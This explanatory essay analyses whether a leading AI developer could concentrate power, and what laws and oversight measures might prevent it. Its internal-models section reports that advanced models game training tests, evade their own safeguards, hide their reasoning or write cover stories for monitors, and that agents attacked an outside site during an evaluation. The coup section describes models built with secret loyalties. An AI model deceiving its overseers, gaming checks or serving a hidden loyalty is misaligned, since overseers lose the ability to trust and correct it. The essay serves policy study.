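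Speed alone could cause this problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the past century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. Because people wouldn't think any faster, it would be as if everybody were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Many institutions also work to fixed schedules. The US drug regulator must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may have delayed the country's first Covid vaccine.

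Whether one actor could vastly out-think the others depends on the pace of AI research. At the recent pace, a three-month lead makes the leader's software only about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's, which is far too little to outwit every court and government. The ratio reaches 32 only if the leader's research speeds up tenfold three months before the rival's does. The argument about checks is therefore much weaker without an intelligence explosion. The argument also depends on which models courts and regulators can use. A regulator that rents Birch's model is only as far behind Alder as Birch is, but one that relies on human staff falls further behind with every release.

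Chan and colleagues give several reasons why checks might survive. AI could surpass people in narrow fields, such as hacking and mathematics, long before it surpasses them generally, which would give society more time to respond. New technologies would still need experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval. Capabilities could also spread to rivals, and some might help defenders more than attackers.

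### How a small group could seize power

Rulers, even dictators, have always depended on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to obey. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence and let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

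The formula for long chains of steps, pⁿ, gives a rough idea of how much the need for people's cooperation protects against a coup. Suppose that a coup needs 1,000 people and that each has a 99% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is about 0.004%. If AI does most of the work and the coup needs only 20 people, the chance is 82%. The real difference is probably smaller, because a coup can succeed despite some refusals and because soldiers and officials watch one another before deciding, so either obedience or refusal can spread.

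Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors. A leader could have an AI workforce loyal only to them, so that nobody in the chain of command would refuse an illegal order. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into a model during its development, so that it appeared to serve its users but would act for someone else when it mattered. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

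A lead over other developers matters most when a group seeks power through exclusive access to the most capable models. A president could build a loyal AI army with models no better than anyone else's, provided they were good enough to replace soldiers. Exclusive access can also arise inside a company, if a few executives can use a model their colleagues can't. A close race between developers makes it less likely that one company is far ahead, but it doesn't prevent those executives from secretly misusing a model.

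Forethought's summary *AI-enabled coups* names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup. These groups would use different methods. In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson discussed elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks and balances, plotters who turn existing military forces against the state, and private groups that build their own AI-controlled forces. A company without political or military allies would have to build its own forces, which would be hard to do without anyone noticing.

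Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, so the case for taking it seriously rests on reasoning about systems that don't exist yet. Davidson also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' work, so the two arguments aren't independent. A wider group of experts shares the general concern. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. The experts placed the centralisation of power among the five most severe, and gave it more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions.

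These estimates are hard to interpret. A financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, as did a million deaths or civilisation-scale harm to democracy. The experts also gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, so they may have been pessimistic in general. And power can become centralised in many ways that don't involve one developer's lead over another.

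### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

In 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was too good at breaking into software for a general release, and it chose about 40 organisations that could use the model. They could look for flaws in their own software and repair them before attackers had a similar tool. Other organisations had to wait or use a weaker model.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access to a model of roughly this skill |
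|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff |
| April 7 | About 40 organisations that Anthropic selected |
| April 23 | ChatGPT users, through OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with restrictions on hacking |
| June | The general public, through Anthropic's Fable 5 |

Anthropic, a private company, decided who could use the best hacking tool then known to the public, and its choice affected the security of people who had never dealt with the company. While it had no rival, it could have asked for something in return for access, such as high fees or political favours.

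This control did not last long, however, because GPT-5.5 arrived 58 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. Organisations that Anthropic had turned away could now go to OpenAI, so Anthropic was much less able to impose terms. It still kept its lead in writing full exploits until later in the year.

A less scrupulous company could have spent those 58 days using the model to collect flaws in widely used software, telling nobody and saving attacks on them for later. GPT-5.5 would have ended its lead in skill, but each attack would have kept working until somebody repaired the flaw. Anthropic instead helped its partners find and repair flaws, which reduced what anyone could do with a model like its own.

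Anthropic's restraint is some evidence of how Anthropic behaves, but little evidence of what another company would do, or what Anthropic would do under greater pressure. OpenAI's quick arrival with a similar model is better evidence against lasting private control, because it didn't depend on anyone's good intentions. But if OpenAI had not already been developing that model, Anthropic and the 40 organisations might have had the hacking skills of Anthropic's model to themselves for the 6 to 18 months that Anthropic expected.

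### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The second event involved *cryptography*, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers discovered the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly told the US government and are keeping the methods secret. The weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, which governments adopted because future quantum computers may break older cryptography.

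The US government had already warned the public, without naming the companies. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three agencies announced on December 2 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, told operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

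A secret way to break widely used cryptography would be one of the clearest examples of power from a narrow capability. Whoever had it could read other people's messages without their knowledge, including past messages they had collected in encrypted form. The NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that AI companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

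The companies' knowledge still put them in an unusual position. For months, a few researchers and officials knew about weaknesses in systems that banks, governments and ordinary people relied on. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that even the NCSC, an agency of a close US ally, learned of the discovery indirectly, from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but referred questions about its origin to the NSA.

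Anthropic and OpenAI also know what to fix first. They plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. A presidential order from June gives US agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest. The companies' earlier dates may not be due to inside knowledge, since a company can replace its software more easily than a government can, and both companies have urged everyone else to hurry too. But outsiders have to decide how fast to move without knowing which methods are weak or how weak they are.

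Other parts of the story count against the idea that one developer could gain lasting power this way. Two rivals made such discoveries at roughly the same time, and VandeHei reports that Google had made similar progress to a lesser extent. A company that tried to exploit its discovery in secret would have risked a rival reporting a similar one. Telling people to change their cryptography also makes an attack on it less valuable, so the companies gave up some of the power they might have had. Outsiders can't tell how long either company was the only one with such a discovery, because both are withholding the exact dates.

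The government was involved from early on, and the companies consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked them to pause this line of research, partly because it feared China might steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA has disputed such reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

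If that account is right, the US government already has more control over leading developers than the public knew. A company that wanted to misuse its strongest model would have to hide that model from an agency with the technical skill to examine it. But a few companies and an intelligence agency would also share knowledge of dangerous capabilities that courts, legislators and voters can't examine. Davidson and colleagues describe coups by heads of state as well as by company leaders, so a government's control over a company removes only part of the danger.

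### Keeping the strongest models inside

According to Parekh's summary of a November 24 Axios report, which drew on more than two dozen sources, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. The employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones altogether.

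They were mainly concerned about control. More capable models are better at cheating on the tests that developers use to train them, sometimes by getting around their own safeguards. Developers also check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but Axios' sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story to satisfy the people watching. Axios relied on company insiders who agreed to speak, so its report can't show how many of their colleagues agree.

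Keeping a model internal would reduce misuse by outsiders. If one user in 100,000 would attempt a serious attack, releasing the model to ten million people would give about 100 attackers access to it. Among 1,000 employees, the same rate would probably mean no attackers. Keeping the model internal would also prevent competitors from training their own models on its outputs (distillation), though it would not prevent theft.

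The same decision would give more power to the people who could still use the model. The company's staff could use it for research, business strategy or lobbying while everyone else worked with something weaker. Outsiders couldn't test it, notice what it made possible or prepare a defence. An Anthropic mathematician recently used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The public heard about it because the company wanted people to know, but a company would have much less reason to announce that an internal model had found a way to manipulate a market.

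Parekh estimates that one research run at Anthropic used about ten times as many tokens as a $200-a-month subscriber could get from a top public model in the same time. The run used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, while a subscriber who used the plan to its limit would get about 3 million. This gap applies only to subscriptions, because a large business can buy as many tokens as it can afford. But no outsider can buy access to a model that the company keeps to itself.

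A model can cause harm outside the company that built it without being publicly released, as when OpenAI agents in an internal evaluation attacked Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't by itself make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

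Restricted access to a model is a compromise between a general release and complete secrecy. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview away from most potential attackers while letting about 40 other organisations learn what it could do. Partners that are independent of the developer can warn others about a dangerous capability or object if the developer misuses it, but those that depend on the developer for continued access have a reason to keep quiet.

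### What a leader still needs from other people

Governments have legal and physical power that no AI company can match. They can fine a company, seize its computers and arrest its executives. This is consistent with Christiano's prediction that a dominant firm would be more likely to lose its assets than to take everyone else's, and with the reported rejection of unreleased models. A slightly better model would not give a developer the army or powerful allies it would need to resist a government openly.

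A government can use these powers only if it knows what is happening and wants to use them. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only US federal agency with the expertise and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption crisis. If the NSA missed something, no other agency could easily catch the mistake. A government might also prefer to use the leading developer's advantage rather than limit it, particularly if it feared another country. The company could then gain power with the government's help, though it would have to share it.

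Developers also depend on suppliers and investors. The owner of rented chips can end the contract, investors can refuse to provide more money, and a large data centre uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. But suppliers and investors can only stop a plan they know about. They earn money from the leader's growth, so they have little reason to object until that growth threatens them directly. If the developer could carry out its plan on chips it was already renting, they would also have little time to respond.

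Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, raise a different objection. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capability. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Suppose discovering a drug takes four years and testing it takes six. A company whose AI made the discovery instantly would still need six years to bring the drug to market. A rival that needed a month for the discovery would be only a month behind.

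The argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but didn't behave like a separate superintelligent species. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is close to doing open-ended research by itself. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic doesn't contradict this, because AI can make human researchers much faster without being able to replace them.

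These delays matter more in markets and weapons programmes, which involve customers, factories and long approval processes. A lead of a few months there could easily end before it brought any power. Hacking and code-breaking involve far fewer people. An attack on a computer network can succeed in hours, and a stolen secret can be used without waiting for approval. Kapoor and colleagues' objection is therefore weakest here, where a small difference in skill has made the largest measured difference in results.

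Courts, regulators and legislatures are also slow to adapt, which can help a leading developer. A government may take years to learn how to supervise the developer, just as a bank may take years to adopt its new model. Kapoor and colleagues recognise this and want serious reform of institutions. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would give regulators, journalists and rival companies tools similar to the leader's. If Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models for internal use only, as some of their employees favour, that expectation will be wrong for those models.

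## Rules that could limit the concentration of power

A leading developer would have less power if its rivals, governments and critics had models as good as its own. But people who wanted to misuse such a model could then get one more easily. Restricting access keeps the model away from those people but leaves more power with whoever can still use it. Most proposed rules would either widen or restrict access, and which is better depends on the capability.

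### When to spread a capability and when to restrict it

The case for restriction is strongest when a single actor can cause a disaster by misusing a model. Suppose a model could help build a biological weapon, and each organisation that holds it has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing it or letting it be stolen. The yearly risk that this happens at least once rises from 0.1% with one holder to 63% with 1,000 independent holders. If one holder misuses the model, the other 999 can't necessarily use it to protect everybody. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

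The case for spreading a capability is strongest when it is dangerous mainly because other people lack it. If every lobbyist had an equally persuasive model, none would gain much advantage from it. Spreading a capability also makes sense where defenders can act as fast as attackers. Chan and colleagues think this may be true of computer security, because both sides can work at the speed of AI. Restricting a capability relies on the few holders staying trustworthy, and even a well-run company could become less trustworthy under a new chief executive.

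Some capabilities don't fit neatly into either case. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) mention a long dispute over whether the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries has made peace more secure, as some scholars believe. That argument relies on deterrence, so it could apply to a handful of states that can identify and punish one another, but not to thousands of anonymous users.

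A developer can also spread the use of a model without giving the model away. It can monitor customers who use the model on its servers and cut them off, but it can't recall a file that people have downloaded. It can also give defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This gives them limited time, because open-weight models have recently matched the leading models within several months.

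Releasing the leading developer's model openly might not weaken that developer much. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that open models may fail to spread power if the best closed models stay ahead, or if people need a lot of capital to profit from the open ones. In either case, an open release would give more people a dangerous capability while the company with the most chips kept its advantage.

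### What companies would have to report

Regulators can't respond to a widening lead they don't know about. Reporting rules therefore address the argument's last premise, that existing checks come too late.

Chan and colleagues give governments three priorities: find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. They want this work done in advance, since an explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. For the first priority, they suggest that companies send standardised reports to governments and outside auditors, covering:

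- whether an explosion is likely, including how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI researchers;
- whether one has begun, including AI's share of research contributions and the pace of improvement in algorithms;
- whether people are still in control, including how the company decides to use a model more widely inside, who oversees it and what has gone wrong.

The second priority includes slowing automated research, though this raises its own problems, and using tax incentives, prizes or grants of computing power to direct more effort to safety and neglected diseases. It also includes reducing the risk of war, for example by sharing incident reports and rehearsing an intelligence explosion in war games. For the third priority, governments would write emergency plans, learn to use AI safely in their own work and build defences against misuse.

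*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026 with the same lead author, turns the first priority into 14 measures. The table's last column shows how reluctant a company might be to share each figure because doing so would help rivals or embarrass the company.

| Measure | What the company would record | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Research tests | AI's scores on tasks such as reproducing a published paper | Low |
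| Comparison with people | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Low to moderate |
| Oversight tests | Share of staged sabotage attempts that its monitoring catches | Low to moderate |
| Misalignment tests | Models' tendency to deceive, cheat or sabotage in tests | Low to moderate |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | Researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Low |
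| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as starting a large training run | High |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent doing research and hours spent directing or checking AI | Low to moderate |
| Defects | Share of AI-produced work with faults, and when staff found them | Moderate to high |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Moderate to high |
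| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high |
| Use of compute | Division between training, experiments, internal AI work and customers | High |
| Capital share | Compute costs as a share of research spending | Moderate |
| Permissions | What AI may do with and without human approval | Moderate to high |

### What a regulator could learn about a lead

Compute efficiency is the most direct sign of a widening lead, provided that each company reports its own figure. If Birch needs a quarter as much compute as a year ago to reach a given score, and Alder needs a sixteenth, then Birch's software has become four times as efficient and Alder's 16 times. The ratio of Alder's efficiency to Birch's has therefore grown fourfold in a year. A regulator could calculate this without seeing either company's methods.

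How Alder divides its compute could provide an earlier warning. If it moved a large share of its chips from paying customers to internal AI researchers, it would give up revenue, presumably because it expected the research to be worth more. Staff surveys and time records could then show whether researchers were getting more done. No single figure would be enough, since the capital share, for example, also rises when chips become more expensive.

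Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report four measures confidentially to governments: high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the use of compute and the capital share. Compute efficiency is not one of them. They also suggest that governments might receive some figures only as totals for the whole industry. Companies would be more willing to share figures this way, but the totals would hide a widening lead. Suppose three developers of equal size each devote 20% of their compute to AI researchers. If the leader then raises its share to 50% and the others stay at 20%, the average rises to 30%, the same as if all three had moved to 30%.

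Even separate figures could mislead a regulator. Most of the measures record automation that has already happened. Companies may also define a task or a defect differently, and a company that feared government intervention could understate how much it had automated. Outside researchers could check some of the figures, but only if the company gave them access.

A small change in the figures could also accompany a much larger change in research speed. If AI does its share of the work instantly and that share rises from 90% to 99%, research goes from ten times its old speed to 100 times. Compute efficiency has a different limitation, since it measures how little compute a company needs to reach an old score, not how high its best model can score. None of the 14 measures would show whether executives were using a model to influence an election.

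### Auditors and insiders

An outside audit can catch a false report and show someone other than a company's managers what its models can do. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent tests before a company uses a model internally, or place auditors permanently inside some companies. The US already stations government inspectors at nuclear power plants. An inspector on site every day could notice a sudden acceleration in progress long before an annual audit would.

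Audits fail when the auditor depends on the company for money or information. The company may also control what the public learns, as Anthropic did by redacting METR's assessment. An audit may also test for the wrong thing. A company that promises to guard against biological weapons and does so will pass, even if it has moved far ahead of its rivals.

Rules about who may direct a company's strongest models could make it harder to turn the models' results into power. A company could require several people to approve any large or unusual task, keep records that no executive can delete, and train its models to refuse illegal orders. If one senior employee in 100 would approve an illegal use, and each decides independently, requiring three approvals instead of one reduces the chance of approval from one in 100 to one in a million. A chief executive who chooses all three approvers could remove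 most of that protection.

The list of permissions in the table would help a regulator check compliance with such rules, though Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that managers may grant exceptions easily and approve requests without thinking. These rules would make it harder for a few people to exploit the gap between companies, but would not change the gap itself. They would be useful even in a close race.

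### Guaranteed access and competition law

A government could require the leader to share access to its best model. If rivals could rent the model as soon as the leader's own researchers had it, the leader would find it much harder to widen its lead. Courts, regulators and legislators might also respond in time if they could use it. Chan and colleagues recommend AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government, and timely access for citizens and civil society groups so they can detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

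Alder could weaken such a rule by limiting how much Birch could use the model or by offering a worse version. But a rule that gave rivals full access would reduce the reward for building a better model. Every extra user also adds some risk of theft or misuse, so access for defenders and public bodies is easier to justify than access for everybody.

Competition law can limit the power a developer gains through the market. Authorities can block a merger, stop a leading developer from buying up the supply of chips, or prevent it from barring customers from using a rival. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that authorities should look at the whole chain of chips, cloud services, models and distribution. Competing models may all run on one company's cloud, which gives that company power over all of them even when customers can choose between models.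 The paper recommends *interoperability*, meaning that customers can move their data and software between providers. This would reduce the price a leader could charge customers who would otherwise find it expensive to switch.

Marciniak considers competition enforcement necessary but insufficient. It can do little about a company that pulls ahead by doing better research, since authorities usually act against unfair conduct, not skill. Cases also take years. And competition law can work against safety if rivals fear that an agreement to slow down would count as an illegal cartel.

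### Limits on chips and agreed slowdowns

Chips are easier to control than ideas because they are physical objects, and large numbers of them need large buildings and a lot of electricity. A government can restrict who buys them, limit how many a company uses for one purpose, or monitor the data centres. Chan and colleagues suggest working with data centre operators on ways to pause particular research jobs. Such controls could limit the leading developer's ability to widen its lead.

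A fixed limit on chips weakens as software improves. If software efficiency doubles every six months, a company that obeys the same limit for two years can do 16 times as much with its chips by the end. Whether a limit widens or narrows the gap depends on whom it covers. US export controls help preserve the American lead by holding back Chinese companies. Limits on the leader would narrow the gap, but in the RAND simulations, denying a leader chips and research seldom prevented an extreme gap once technology had become self-reinforcing. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse the power to set limits by slowing every company except one that it favoured.

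An agreed slowdown would apply to all developers, and its effect would depend on when it began. Suppose Alder is three months ahead and the two companies agree, before either accelerates, never to exceed twice the old pace of research. Alder's software then becomes about twice as efficient as Birch's, whereas it would become 32 times as efficient if both companies eventually sped up tenfold. But if they agree only after Alder's software is 32 times as efficient, slowing both companies preserves the gap, and Birch needs longer to close it.

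A government could limit speed indirectly, by capping how much capabilities may increase in a given period or by allowing further development only after a company has met safety requirements. Chan and colleagues suggest both. These rules would give courts and regulators more time, but the companies would need a way to check one another, and secret research on ordinary chips would be hard to detect. An agreement that left out a developer close behind the leader could also allow that developer to take the lead.

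### Public ownership and sharing the gains

A government could build its own computing centre, buy part of a developer or take it over. California has begun the smallest of these steps with SB 53, which sets up a group to plan a public cloud called CalCompute. Such a centre could let universities test companies' claims without renting chips from the companies they are studying, but it would not let them compete with the leading developers. A centre with 10,000 standard AI chips would have about 0.6% of the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

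Full public ownership would end a company's private control, but it would put the head of state in control of both the best models and the army. That would increase the risk of the coups that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Whether public ownership is safer depends on whether courts and legislators could inspect the project and stop it.

A less drastic option is to share the money AI companies make. Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers, artists and other producers of information to bargain as groups with the companies that train AI on their work. They argue that information is so cheap to copy that its price in a competitive market falls towards zero, and whoever can process the most of it captures most of its value. Organisations acting for large groups of producers could demand payment and set conditions on how companies use the material. Governments would have to make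 clear that this cooperation doesn't break competition law.

Collective bargaining could spread income and give more people a say over AI, but it would do less to narrow the gap between developers. If every developer paid the same large fee, the richest could afford it most easily. Bargaining power would also shrink if developers trained mainly on data from their own models. And a share of a company's profits doesn't let anyone stop that company from misusing a model.

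### The rules as they stand

Three US states have passed similar laws for frontier developers. Most duties in these laws apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Reports of serious incidents | Internal use | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Within 15 days | Risk summaries, normally every three months | Not required |
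| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Risk summaries, normally every three months | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Risk summaries every three months | Yearly, from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No public legal duty | Internal controls | Auditors due by 31 December |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | Shared alerts, with no deadline | No common limits | Testing "where appropriate" |

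The California law, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), comes closest to addressing power in its rules on the internal use of models. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks. But it must publish a report on a model only when it makes that model available to others. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a late amendment removed the internal assessments from public disclosure.

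The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow and doesn't cover winning a market or gaining influence over a government. The risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped create a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The part about cyberattacks therefore wouldn't cover an executive who closely supervised a model while it attacked a rival, though he would still be breaking ordinary criminal law.

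New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act uses the same definition of risk as California's law. Under the amendment's text, from the New York State Senate, a fall in the value of shares is not damage, so investors' losses would not count if a leading developer overtook the rival they had invested in. But the New York office may pass summaries about internal use to other government bodies, while California's provision on sharing reports names only incident reports and reports from employees.

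New York also requires large developers to disclose their owners, which could show who would control a capability lead. Private companies have to name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but publicly traded companies have to name only those with at least 50%, so a founder with 40% would not appear.

Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it follows the same template as the other two laws, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a move away from relying on companies' own reports. Auditors must have expertise in frontier safety, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says they will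 judge whether a company has substantially complied with the law. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report. California considered a similar requirement in a draft of SB 53, which a California State Assembly analysis says delayed yearly audits until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

The main commitment at the federal level is the White House accord of 29 September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards, and reports that the White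 House was considering making them binding.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies in the accord agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. The auditors could learn about an unusually capable internal model before any state regulator does. Whether they could tell anyone outside the company would depend on terms that the companies have not yet put into practice.

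The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is weaker. The Next Web reports that the Call includes outside testing and shared warnings but no deadlines or common risk limits (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Google, Meta, the US and China did not.

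The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to disclose how much compute they used in training. According to Chan and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, like the California and New York laws, either covers internal AI research poorly or doesn't specify what companies must measure. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* considers arguments for and against reading the Act as covering models that a company uses only internally. The EU's Digital Markets Act addresses power more directly by restricting how the largest online platforms treat businesses that depend on them. But it concerns market power, and a developer could gain a large research lead without selling anything new.

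All these rules mainly address each developer's own safety or its conduct in a market. The three state laws impose the same reporting duties on a large developer whether it is far ahead of its rivals or barely keeping up, and none requires a company to compare its research speed with theirs.

### A model that does research five times as fast

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 Alder, which meets the thresholds in all three state laws, finds that its unreleased model does AI research five times as fast as its rivals' models. The model has caused no harm, and Alder has no plans to sell it.

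Alder doesn't have to tell Birch, its customers or the public about its fivefold advantage. It doesn't have to file an incident report either, because no incident has occurred. If it assesses the model for catastrophic risk, it has to send summaries to the state offices, normally within about three months. But the summaries cover risks such as loss of control, so they don't have to mention the advantage.

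The gap could grow a lot in the meantime. The table assumes that Birch's software keeps doubling in efficiency every six months. In the faster case, Alder has five times as much research labour and its software improves five times as fast as Birch's. In the slower case, a shortage of chips for experiments reduces this to about 2.2 times as fast, following Cotra's reasoning that labour and experiments matter about equally.

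| Time after discovery | What the state laws require by then | Growth in the gap, slower case | Growth in the gap, faster case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | Nothing, since there has been no incident | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | Summaries of any internal risk assessments | 1.5 times | 4 times |
| 11 months | The first Illinois audits begin | 5 times | 160 times |

Some people might find out sooner. An auditor hired under the White House accord could see the results if Alder had signed the accord and granted enough access. An employee who thought the model was dangerous could report it to California, which could pass the report to the federal government. Alder might also tell the government voluntarily, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptography findings.

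The state offices could do little with the news, because the state laws don't forbid a company from being five times as fast as its rivals. New York's office could alert other agencies, and the state's attorney general could seek a fine if Alder had lied or broken its own safety framework. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic was earning about every eight minutes in August 2026.

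A regulator with the powers that Chan and colleagues propose could compare Alder's compute efficiency with Birch's, require better monitoring, or ask a data centre to pause some of Alder's research. But even if it stopped all of Alder's research after three months, Birch would need about four months at its old pace to close the extra gap in the slower case, and a year in the faster one. The regulator could instead make Alder rent the model to Birch immediately. That would stop Alder's lead from growing, but two companies would then be using AI that did research five times as fast, and the regulator would have to keep up with both.
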